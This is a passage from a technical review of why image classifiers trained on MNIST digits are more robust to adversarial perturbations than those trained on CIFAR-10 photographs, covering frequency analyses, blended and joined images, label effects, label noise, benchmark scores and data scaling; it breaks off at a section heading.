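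On MNIST, a small change at low frequencies was enough to change the predicted class, but high-frequency changes had to be much larger. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the decision boundary was nearly the same at all frequencies. This pattern depended little on the architecture, and ResNet-18 was among the networks tested on both datasets. The object networks therefore appear to use patterns from the whole range of frequencies, while the digit networks rely mostly on broad shapes.

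To check whether the data caused this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST, the distances largely swapped too, and the networks became sensitive at high frequencies. The architecture alone would not have produced that change. On CIFAR-10, the swap had little visible effect because the distances were already nearly uniform.

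They also removed the higher frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The retrained networks became insensitive to high-frequency changes and lost only three to five percentage points of accuracy on the original test images. Networks trained on the original images classified only 27% to 61% of the filtered images correctly, depending on the architecture. High-frequency detail thus adds only a little accuracy on photographs, but networks trained on unfiltered images come to depend on it.

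Removing the higher frequencies from MNIST did not lower accuracy, even though they contain predictive patterns. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the low frequencies instead, a ResNet-18 trained on the filtered images reached 98.71% accuracy on similarly filtered test images. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary digits classified only 15.73% of those test images correctly, so it had hardly learned the high-frequency patterns. The likely reason is that broad shapes already classify digits almost perfectly, so learning fine detail can reduce the training loss only slightly.

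So the two datasets may differ more in which patterns a network needs to classify the images than in which patterns they contain. However, high-frequency patterns are not always fragile, and low-frequency perturbations can still fool a digit network.

A rough calculation suggests that using every frequency band instead of one can bring the decision boundary at most four times closer, if the distance within each band stays the same. For a linear classifier with score s and weights w, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is |s|/‖w_band‖ within one band and |s|/‖w‖ over all bands. A 32 × 32 image has 16 separate bands of 8 × 8 frequencies. If the boundary is equally far away in each, ‖w‖ is √16 = 4 times ‖w_band‖, so the overall distance is a quarter of the distance in one band. The nearly matching pair of networks described earlier differed by a factor of eight under L2 attacks,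 so the object network's boundary was probably closer within individual bands as well.

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary furthest away at high frequencies on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network largely stopped using high frequencies even though the training perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues take this as a sign that small changes to the training images can switch a network from one set of features to another.

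The swapped images also show that which features a network uses depends on how well its architecture suits the data. Swapping frequencies leaves every L2 distance between images unchanged, so the limit on any classifier's L2 robustness should stay about the same. But after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1 was 52.4% on the normal images and 37.2% on the swapped ones. On MNIST, at a budget of 2, it was 80.3% on the normal images and 82.0% on the swapped ones. The researchers did not tune the training settings for the swapped images, which may explain part of the drop on CIFAR-10.

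## Changing the task while keeping the images

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in both their images (pen strokes versus photographs) and their labels (digits versus objects). To separate the effects of these differences, researchers have blended digits with photographs, joined them into one picture, and relabelled images without altering them.

On the same blended images, networks that classify the digit are about three to six times as robust as networks that classify the object. But a digit is a sharper and simpler pattern than an object, so the comparison changes which part of the image the network relies on as well as the task. Relabelling the same images more finely makes networks somewhat more robust, and wrong labels make them less robust. Neither effect is likely to explain most of the robustness gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

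### Half digit, half photograph

Kunhardt and colleagues created their Fusion dataset by averaging an enlarged digit M with a photograph C, pixel by pixel:

F = 0.5M + 0.5C

Each blend has two correct labels, one for the digit and one for the object. The researchers trained 20 networks of each architecture to classify the digit and 20 to classify the object, with the same settings as in their main experiment. Both groups were tested on the same blends. The training program shuffled the digits and photographs and blended them again before every epoch, so the same blend almost never appeared twice in a network's training, and the photograph could not be used to predict the digit.

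The table gives the normalised robustness R of the fully trained networks, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns repeat the scores for unblended images.

| Architecture | Blends, digit task | Blends, object task | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.239 (0.004) | 0.087 (0.004) | 0.521 | 0.097 |
| ResNet50 | 0.296 (0.018) | 0.084 (0.007) | 0.572 | 0.139 |
| Fully connected | 0.150 (0.001) | 0.023 (0.0001) | 0.313 | 0.034 |

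The digit networks scored 2.7 times as high as the object networks for LeNet, 3.5 times as high for ResNet50 and 6.5 times as high for the fully connected network. They also scored higher at every earlier checkpoint, except after one epoch for LeNet and ResNet50.

Those two exceptions probably mean little. After one epoch, the LeNets on the object task averaged 0.181 with a standard deviation of 0.195. A single network that had not yet learned anything could account for this result. If it gave the same answer for every image, it would score a perfect 1, and if the other 19 scored about 0.14, the standard deviation would be 0.19.

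Kunhardt and colleagues concluded that the task affects robustness, because networks were more robust on the digit task than on the object task with the same images. Blending lowered the scores on both tasks, so they concluded that the image distribution matters too. They suggested that adding a conflicting image makes the pictures more complex and the networks easier to fool.

### How much of the drop is contrast

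Blending also halves the digit's contrast. A black background pixel and a white ink pixel differ by 1 in a plain digit but only by 0.5 in a blend, while the attacker's budget stays the same. By the contrast rule described earlier, an attack of size ε on the blend should work like an attack of size 2ε on the plain digit.

The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose a retrained network ignores the photograph completely and otherwise just rescales what it would have learned from plain digits. If f(ε) is the accuracy of the MNIST network, the accuracy on blends is f(2ε), and the score becomes

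R_blend = 1 / (0.3 · f(0)) × ∫₀^0.3 f(2ε) dε = 1 / (0.6 · f(0)) × ∫₀^0.6 f(u) du

The part of the last integral from 0 to 0.3 contributes exactly half the MNIST score, and the part from 0.3 to 0.6 cannot lower the total. So R_blend should be at least half the MNIST score.

Kunhardt and colleagues did not attack plain digits beyond 0.3, so the size of the extra part is unknown. If accuracy beyond 0.3 were 10%, the level expected from random guessing, the extra part would add about 0.05.

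| Architecture | Half the MNIST score | With 10% accuracy beyond 0.3 | Measured on blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.260 | 0.311 | 0.239 |
| ResNet50 | 0.286 | 0.337 | 0.296 |
| Fully connected | 0.156 | 0.207 | 0.150 |

Lower contrast alone would account for between two thirds and all of the drop, depending on the architecture and on the accuracy beyond 0.3. ResNet50's score is within the predicted range, while LeNet's is 8% below it and the fully connected network's is 4% below. The runs vary too little for chance to explain these shortfalls, so something besides rescaling probably lowered the scores slightly.

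The photograph could be responsible, since it acts as clutter behind the digit. But the calculation also makes assumptions that may not hold:

- **Training finds the rescaled network.** This is more likely for ResNet50, which uses batch normalisation, than for the other two architectures if they have no normalisation.
- **FGSM works equally well on both kinds of network.** The MNIST networks saw the same digits in every epoch, which may have made them too confident for FGSM to work well. Fresh blends in every epoch make memorising harder, so FGSM may have been more effective on them.
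- **The attacker has equal room.** If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can't darken the background of a plain digit but can usually darken the background of a blend.
- **Clean accuracy is the same.** This seems to be true. The fully trained digit networks started from about the same accuracy on blends as on plain digits.

The existing measurements are enough to test directly whether contrast explains the drop, without new training. Kunhardt and colleagues attacked the blends at budgets of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and plain digits at twice each budget. If contrast is the explanation, accuracy on the blends at each budget should match accuracy on plain digits at twice that budget. A further control would blend each digit with uniform grey instead of a photograph, which lowers contrast without adding clutter.

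The object scores are too close to zero to test the idea, because R is unreliable in that range, as explained earlier. Half of the CIFAR-10 score is 0.049 for LeNet, 0.069 for ResNet50 and 0.017 for the fully connected network, and all three measured scores on blends are higher. But the fully connected network's 0.023 is barely above the score of a network that fails at the smallest budget, and a rebound to chance accuracy could have raised the other two scores.

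So the lower scores on blends are weak evidence that image complexity reduces robustness. The image distribution does matter in the sense that contrast is a property of the images. But Pan and Zufelt had already measured the effect of contrast by halving it in digits, without a conflicting image.

### The same pixels but a different signal

The comparison between the two tasks avoids the contrast problem because blending halves the contrast of both the digit and the photograph. Their remaining contrast is also similar, since the pixel statistics given earlier imply that the digit contributes a standard deviation of about 0.15 to the blend and the photograph about 0.13.

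However, the digit in the blend is still nearly black and white. Where the digit is black, the blended value is half the photograph's value, so it is at most 0.5. Where the digit is white, the blended value is at least 0.5. A threshold at 0.5 therefore recovers a purely black-and-white digit from an unattacked blend, whatever the photograph shows.

An attack can push only some pixels across this threshold. Where the photograph has value c, the blend is (1 − c)/2 below the threshold on the background and c/2 above it on the ink. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can push a background pixel across only where the photograph is brighter than 0.8, and an ink pixel only where the photograph is darker than 0.2. No similar rule identifies the object in the photograph from its pixels.

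Ordinary training mostly fails to produce effective thresholds, so the digit networks may not use this one. They can still benefit from the digit's outline, which is a step of 0.5 in all three colour channels. Differences between neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually much smaller, and blending halves them.

The two tasks also differ in clean accuracy. Naming the digit in a blend is about as easy as naming a plain digit, while naming the object is hard even without a digit on top. R only partly corrects for this difference.

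In the Fusion experiment, properties of the whole image, such as its size and overall contrast, are the same for both tasks, yet the digit networks are still more robust. Those properties alone therefore can't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show that naming digits is inherently more robust than naming objects, because the labels also determine whether the network has to classify a sharp overlay or a faint photograph.

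### Joined images with one label

In the Fusion dataset, only one of the two pictures predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied images in which both do in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They stacked a digit and a photograph into one image of 64 × 32 pixels. Every image in one class contained a 0 and an automobile, and every image in the other contained a 1 and a truck. A network could learn the label from either half or from both.

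They trained four modern convolutional architectures, including ResNet50, on 50,000 of these images. To find out which half a network used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. They scored the networks by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of the classes.

Replacing the photographs left the AUC at 1.00 for every architecture, while replacing the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.54. The networks had relied on the digit alone, and two other choices of digit and object classes gave the same result. Yet the photographs contained nearly enough information on their own, since a GoogLeNet trained only on automobiles and trucks reached 95.4% accuracy.

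A simple example helps explain why a network fails to learn a useful feature. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and the first input always equals y. The second input is 0 when y = −1, and is +1 or −1 with equal probability when y = +1. Either input alone predicts the label perfectly, but a network can use the second only if it can combine two cut-offs, one on each side of zero. The average product of the second input and the label is zero, so a linear rule gains nothing from that input.

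Gradient descent finds the linear rule first. Shah and colleagues prove that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on data that also contain many noise inputs, its weights on the first input become far larger than those on the second. By then the network already classifies nearly every image correctly. They call this preference for the linear rule simplicity bias.

Simplicity bias affects robustness because a classifier that uses both inputs can be harder to fool than one that uses only the simpler input. Shah and colleagues trained a DenseNet121 on the joined images and looked for a single L2 perturbation that would fool it on many images. The digit half received 99.3% of the perturbation budget.

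Adversarial training made the networks much more robust to L∞ attacks at ε = 0.3.

| Architecture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.0% | 98.1% |
| ResNet50 | 0.1% | 98.2% |

According to Shah and colleagues, the adversarially trained networks still ignored the photographs. Their table seems to contradict this, because it lists accuracies of about 50% under the heading for randomised photographs. The heading should probably refer to randomised digits, since the column gives the same accuracies for the ordinary networks, which the AUC tests had shown to ignore the photographs. Relying on the digit also makes sense at ε = 0.3, because little in the photographs would survive such a large attack.

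Shah and colleagues argue that the networks would be more robust if they used both halves. Their argument is plausible for L2 attacks, because the attacker would have to divide the budget between the halves. But it matters little for the L∞ results above, where digits alone already gave 98% to 99% and the attacker can change every pixel of both halves.

Later work repeated the result with ten classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) paired each digit with one CIFAR-10 class during training and paired them at random during testing. The network relied mainly on the digit, although the test labels followed the photographs. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) also used ten classes and added a training penalty to make networks use the photographs as well as the digits.

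*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that networks reduced to their top ranks, which it treats as the most important features, do respond to the photographs. This suggests that an ordinary network can learn something about the objects without using it in its final answer.

Joined images show that a network's robustness depends on which of several predictive patterns it uses, even when the images and labels are fixed. The Fusion dataset could not show this. Digit images offer simple patterns that are also fairly robust, but a network trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs cannot use them because the photographs contain no digits.

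### Digits in photographs

SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, reverses the Fusion design by keeping MNIST's ten digit classes and changing the images. Its images are colour photographs of the same size as those in CIFAR-10, with shadows, blur and uneven backgrounds. SVHN networks should be about as robust as MNIST networks if robustness comes from the task of naming digits, or about as robust as CIFAR-10 networks if the appearance of the images matters more.

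The available evidence favours the appearance of the images as the explanation for the digit advantage. In the measurements by Crawford and colleagues described earlier, the smallest L∞ change that altered features shared by ordinary networks was only 1.6 times as large on SVHN, which contains photographed digits, as on CIFAR-10. The smallest changes that fool ordinary networks on MNIST are roughly 7 to 14 times as large as those on CIFAR-10. The two measurements aren't identical, but most of the digit advantage seems to disappear when the digits come from photographs.

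Robust accuracies for the same architecture on all three datasets, at equal perturbation budgets, would be better evidence. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks adversarially on all three, but they did not design their experiments for this comparison. They used a simple convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets for the other two, and added a larger ResNet for SVHN to handle bigger perturbations. SVHN also has more than 600,000 training images, about ten times as many as MNIST, so a fair comparison would need equally large training samples.

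SVHN isn't a perfect control either. House numbers come in printed and painted styles that pens don't produce, and the digits can be lighter or darker than their background, so a network can't rely on the digit being lighter. In the blends, the ink always adds 0.5 to the pixel value. This may be why networks that name digits are fairly robust on blends but seem fragile on house numbers.

### Finer and coarser labels

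Relabelling one set of images avoids comparing two different signals. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares networks trained on the same images with either two or ten labels. Its theory predicts that coarse labels make networks easier to fool, because training merges features that a robust classifier would keep separate.

In the model of Li and colleagues, images of d pixels form k clusters. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ are at right angles to each other and have length √d, and each pixel has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Li and colleagues prove that if half of the clusters belong to class +1 and half to class −1, gradient descent on these two labels gives all the hidden units for a given class nearly the same weights, proportional to the sum of that class's centres.

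An image at the centre μ₁ of class +1 then has a score proportional to

μ₁ · (sum of the class +1 centres) = d

because all the other centres are at right angles to μ₁. An attacker can step away from every centre of class +1 and towards every centre of class −1 at once. A step of L2 length δ lowers the score by δ√(kd), so the score reaches zero at

δ = √(d/k)

A classifier that picks the nearest centre is much harder to fool. Two centres are √(2d) apart, so fooling it takes a change of at least half that distance, or √(d/2). If we ignore the noise and set d = 3,072 (the size of a CIFAR-10 image) and k = 10, an L2 change of about 17.5 fools the averaged network, while the nearest-centre classifier requires a change of at least 39.2.

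If the labels name the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent makes each unit's weights match a single cluster centre. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting network withstands changes of a size proportional to √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Clean accuracy is nearly perfect with either kind of label.

Finer labels don't guarantee this outcome, since Li and colleagues construct a network that classifies every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the averaged one. The advantage depends on which solution gradient descent finds when it starts from small weights with a small learning rate. The theorem also requires the number of pixels to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, which is far from true of real images.

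In experiments on artificial clusters, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 examples did not stop the averaging. Adversarial training partly separated the features and made the network much more robust, though cluster labels made it slightly more robust still. Adversarial training worked best at an L2 budget of 40, close to the 39.2 calculated above.

For real images, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some with all ten labels and others with two. The two labels separated odd from even digits in MNIST, and the first five classes from the last five in CIFAR-10. They converted the ten-class networks to the same two-class tasks by summing the five logits on each side and taking the difference. Under both L2 and L∞ PGD attacks, the networks trained on ten labels kept higher accuracy than those trained on two as the perturbation budget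 grew, on both datasets.

This is better evidence than the Fusion comparison that labels matter, because the two networks train on the same images and are tested on the same task. The attack may be a weakness, since sums of five logits may be much larger than the outputs of a two-class network, and very large gaps between outputs can make gradients less useful to an attacker. An attack that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs would rule this out.

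In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found the same effect on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes also belong to 20 broader groups. They trained one ResNet-50 on the 100 fine labels, then summed its logits within each group to predict the group. They trained another directly on the 20 groups. The network trained on the fine labels had lower error under PGD at every budget they tested.

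Feature averaging could contribute to the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10, since both have ten classes but a class of photographs probably contains more distinct kinds of image. "Dog" covers many breeds, poses and backgrounds, while "7" covers a few ways of writing a 7. However, the model suggests that this can't easily explain the whole gap, because robustness in the model is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clusters. CIFAR-10 would need 64 times as many clusters as MNIST to produce the eightfold L2 difference measured earlier. This figure is only a rough guide, since real classes are not sets of equally spaced clusters.

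The number of classes can't explain the gap directly, because both datasets have ten. But it affects comparisons between other tasks in two opposite ways. Training on more classes can give a network more robust features, as in the experiments above, but testing on more classes gives the attacker more ways to succeed. An attack that changes the prediction from 3 to 5 causes an error if the task is to identify the digit, but not if the task is to decide whether it is odd or even. A network's robust accuracy on coarse groups is therefore at least as high as on the fine classes, provided that the predicted class determines the group.

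### Wrong labels

Labels can also differ in how often they are wrong. A network that fits a mislabelled training image learns a small region of wrong answers around that image, and an attacker can move nearby images into the region. Clean accuracy may barely drop, because few test images lie inside the region.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for any classifier that fits every training label. Suppose the images fall into N equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and each training label is flipped with probability η. With m training examples, every cluster contains a mislabelled image with probability at least 1 − δ if

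m ≥ (N/η) · log(N/δ)

Any two images in a cluster are at most 2ρ apart. If every cluster contains a mislabelled training image, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can turn any test image into one of them, and the robust accuracy is zero. With 100 clusters, 1% of labels flipped and δ = 0.05, about 76,000 examples are enough for this to happen. More data makes the problem worse because each cluster is more likely to contain a wrong label.

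The budget in the theorem is too large to explain ordinary attacks on digits. Two MNIST images of the same digit usually differ by nearly 1 at some pixel, so the L∞ distance between them is far above the 0.3 used in ordinary attacks. If wrong labels make MNIST networks vulnerable at smaller budgets, it must be because the networks spread each error over a wide region, although a classifier could in principle confine the error to the mislabelled image.

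Experiments suggest that networks trained with wrong labels make errors close to many images they classify correctly. Sanyal and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST after giving random labels to varying shares of the training images. As the share increased, the error under PGD attack rose sharply, while the error on clean test images grew much more slowly.

A further experiment examined the cause in a simpler dataset made from one image of a 0 and one of a 1, with random noise added to each copy. When the noise was weak, the network could not distinguish the mislabelled copies from the others, so it failed to fit them and stayed robust. With stronger noise, it used the noise to memorise the wrong labels. Most successful adversarial examples then lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's last hidden layer. The network also learned the correct labels first, so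 stopping training early left it with fewer adversarial examples.

Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in the real training sets of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks fitted these labels, while adversarially trained networks disagreed with the label on every mislabelled example the team had identified. They suggest that adversarial training avoids memorising noise but also fails to learn rare, correctly labelled images, which lowers clean accuracy.

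Another of their experiments only partly supports this. They assigned random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set and trained a network adversarially at ε = 0.3. It misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But if they used all 60,000 training images, 9,000 had random labels, and about 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong. The network would therefore still have fitted roughly 7,000 wrong labels.

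Other work also suggests that the effect of label noise varies. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger guarantee that fitting uniformly random label noise leads to adversarial errors once the sample is large enough. In its experiments, however, natural labelling mistakes did less harm than random ones. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still be nearly as robust as possible against moderate perturbations. The two proofs are compatible if the training examples in Chen, Cao and Gu's setting are too far apart for an attacker to reach a mislabelled one.

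Label noise may contribute to the gap between the datasets, but probably only slightly. CIFAR-10 may have more wrong labels than MNIST, since tiny photographs are harder to label than digits. But Sanyal and colleagues note that networks are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them, and that removing the wrong labels does not make them robust.

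## What remains of the gap after adversarial training and with more data

Adversarial training makes networks more robust on both datasets but does not close the gap between them. The best digit networks keep 96% accuracy at ε = 0.3, while the best object networks keep 74% at the much smaller ε = 8/255.

The gap between digit and object images that remains after adversarial training seems to depend most on the amount of training data. Adversarially trained object networks withstand attacks on nearly all the photographs they trained on, but on far fewer new ones. With more training images, they do better on new photographs.

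### The best robust accuracies so far

Researchers need a standard attack to compare networks from different papers. *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one that searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and one that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The settings are the same for every network, so researchers don't have to tune the attack to each new defence.

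The newest entry in Croce and Hein's MNIST table is from 2020. RobustBench, an online leaderboard whose newest entries are from 2024, currently ranks CIFAR-10 models. A large WideResNet from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) holds first place.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
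|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 98.53% | 88.50% |
| | Best listed, 2020 | 99.26% | 96.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Best without extra or generated images, 2024 | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 75.28% from Bunzel's survey, mentioned in the first section, matches the AutoAttack score of a network with an added processing step called MeanSparse. An attack adapted to that step lowered the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the network second.

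Better attacks have lowered scores on MNIST too. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited other researchers to attack one of their adversarially trained networks. The network kept 96.36% accuracy under FGSM, 92.52% under 100 steps of PGD, and 89.62% when PGD started from 50 random points per image. The most successful submission, from 2021, lowered its accuracy to 88.00%. AutoAttack's 88.50% is only half a point higher, so the MNIST figures in the table are probably close to the true values.

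### Comparing the two budgets

The two best scores differ by 23 percentage points, but the MNIST attacker could change each pixel by nearly ten times as much as the CIFAR-10 attacker. Testing the object networks at 0.3 wouldn't make the comparison fair, because a change of that size does far more damage to a photograph than to a digit image. If CIFAR-10's pixel values followed a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation given earlier, an attacker allowed a change of 0.3 could set about three quarters of them to mid-grey.

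The networks can be compared at the smaller budget of 8/255 without a new experiment, because every change within 8/255 is also within 0.3. A network therefore can't be less robust at 8/255 than at 0.3, so the best MNIST network must score between about 96.3% and its clean accuracy of 99.3% at 8/255. That is 23 to 26 points higher than the best CIFAR-10 network at the same budget. This difference understates the digit network's advantage, since its accuracy is already close to 100%.

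### Robust on training images but not on new ones

Schmidt and colleagues compared accuracy under attack on training and test images. On MNIST, the two stayed fairly close. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network correctly classified nearly all the training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it generalised much better without an attack than with one.

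The CIFAR-10 network had enough capacity to be robust around its training photographs, and adversarial training could make it so. This doesn't prove that a classifier can be robust on new photographs, because a large network can memorise almost anything. But the distances between classes and the evidence from human vision, discussed earlier, suggest that such a classifier exists.

Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They kept the classes balanced and built each larger subset by adding images to the smaller one. For every subset and test budget, they tried several training budgets and kept the best result, because they were studying the dataset rather than any one network.

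On all three datasets, it took significantly more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without an attack. SVHN, by far the largest of the three, had enough images for the accuracy curves to level off, and clean accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. So robustness also requires more data when the task is to recognize digits, at least when the digits come from photographs.

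Ding and colleagues trained on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on the full training sets. Robust test accuracy on MNIST stopped rising at 27,000 images, less than half of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it was still rising with all 50,000. Only MNIST therefore seems large enough for this training method.

Larger networks didn't make up for the missing data. Widening the networks beyond the standard size did not improve robust test accuracy on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, widening still improved robust accuracy on the training images, so the extra capacity mostly helped the networks fit those images.

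Ding and colleagues also found that binarised digits and fully saturated photographs responded differently to more training data, although both contain only black-and-white pixel values. Thresholding the pixels removes the attack in both cases, but the network still has to learn to recognise the binary images, which probably takes more examples for objects than for digits.

### What each doubling of the data adds

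In the artificial tasks of Prach and Lampert, described earlier, a robust learner has to know an arbitrary rule for all but one of the d features. After n examples, it has seen at most a share n/2^(d−1) of the possible combinations and can only guess the rest. Averaged over the possible rules, robust accuracy is therefore at most

½ + n/2ᵈ

Reaching 99% robust accuracy requires at least 4.1 million examples with 23 features. Each added feature doubles that minimum, so 30 features require at least 526 million examples.

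To see whether real images behave similarly, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks. When an image changes by some L2 length, such a network's list of class scores changes by at most the same length. A change of length ε can therefore narrow the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong one's by at most √2 · ε, by lowering the first and raising the second by ε/√2 each. If the correct class leads every other class by more than that, no attack of length ε or less can succeed.

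The share of test images that pass this check is the certified robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy can't be lower than this.

Prach and Lampert used an L2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained longer on smaller subsets so that every run took the same amount of computation. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of robust accuracy, and the full set gave 62%. On MNIST, robust accuracy levelled off as it neared 100%. On CIFAR-100, it barely changed across the smallest training sets. The three datasets seem to trace an S-shaped curve, with MNIST furthest along it.

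CIFAR-100 has as many training photographs as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class. Its best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, far below the best on CIFAR-10. Having fewer examples per class could contribute to this, although 100 classes are also harder to tell apart than 10.

These experiments compare digits and objects at the same budget, but the MNIST networks were smaller. The earlier measurements on ordinary networks also showed that an L2 change of 0.14 is a much weaker attack on digits than on objects.

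Other causes seem less important than the amount of data. Training for longer on the same images helped much less than adding images. Convolutional and fully connected networks did about equally well after long training, so the convolutional networks' built-in bias toward local patterns gave little advantage here. Changing only a setting in the loss function moved one architecture from 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified robustness to 76.8% clean accuracy with 61.7% certified robustness.

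Prach and Lampert suggest that robust accuracy rises slowly because of the effect of intrinsic dimension described earlier. They estimate this dimension at about 28 for CIFAR-10, so doubling the number of images reduces the distance from a new image to its nearest neighbour by only 2.4%. By their estimate, a dataset would need at least 10³¹ images for a typical new photograph to have a neighbour at an L2 distance of about 1. Networks don't need neighbours that close to classify well, but the estimate shows how little of the space 50,000 photographs cover.

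### Detail that robust networks cannot use

Prach and Lampert looked in CIFAR-10 for features like the tiny one in their artificial tasks. They split the images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ranked by how much the images vary along them. They then kept only some of the components and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the result.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
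|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached 85% accuracy with them. The 1-Lipschitz network reached only 9% with the same components, even on its training images. These components are useful for classification, but the classes differ so little along them that an attack can erase the difference.

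The first 16 components have the opposite problem. Without data augmentation, the 1-Lipschitz network reached 97% certified accuracy on the training images, but little of that robustness carried over to new images. Combining these components with the low-variance ones resembles the artificial tasks, in which the large features are hard to generalise from and the small ones are fragile. Most patterns that are both general and robust seem to lie in components 17 to 512.

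This result supports the earlier evidence that photographs contain useful but fragile patterns. Prach and Lampert didn't repeat the test on MNIST, so it doesn't show that digits contain fewer such patterns.

### Generated photographs

If object networks are short of data, extra photographs should help, and diffusion models (programs trained to turn random noise into realistic images) can generate millions of them. On RobustBench, the best WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra images has 57.61% robust accuracy, and the best trained with 50 million generated images has 70.69%. A much smaller PreActResNet-18 reaches 58.50% with 100 million generated images, slightly more than any network trained without them. Training methods also improved over the same years, so the generated images may not explain the whole gain.

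RobustBench lists these networks as using no extra data, presumably because the generators learned from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. In that case, the generated images add no information beyond the originals, so the 58% reached without them doesn't show how much robustness the original data allow. Part of the gap comes from how inefficiently adversarial training uses the data.

Some results of this kind use data beyond CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert cite a 1-Lipschitz network that reached 78.1% certified accuracy with the help of a million generated images, which its developers had filtered using a model trained on 940 million other images.

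Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much further this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas such as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training images. B and E depended on how closely the generated images resembled real ones, and more realistic images lowered the loss.

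According to the formulas, network size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. Bartoldson and colleagues followed this rule to train their leading network on 300 million different generated images. They also trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a percentage point higher than an earlier network with 267 million weights trained with the same amount of computation.

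Even with unlimited generated images of perfect quality, the formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The largest training run measured took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the measurements. It also assumes the same kind of network and training method, so a method that learned more from each image could change it.

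### Larger datasets without small-perturbation attacks

Training on very large collections of photographs also makes networks more robust to other kinds of change, but robustness improves only slowly as the collections grow. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included coloured geometric masks, added objects, blur and noise, and artistic versions of the pictures. None of them used the networks' gradients, and the changes to the images had no size limit.

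The attacks succeeded on an average share of images, in percent, of about

55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

Over the full range of dataset sizes, this share falls from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in data lowers it by 3.2 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowers it by 13.4. Larger models usually had larger training sets, and the formula for data doesn't correct for model size, so the effect of data alone may be even smaller. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, learned from a carefully selected dataset far smaller than those used for some other models.

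This result doesn't contradict the gains on CIFAR-10. Those gains came from adversarial training on many images and concern resistance to very small changes, which Zimmerli and colleagues did not test.

### Where networks and people disagree

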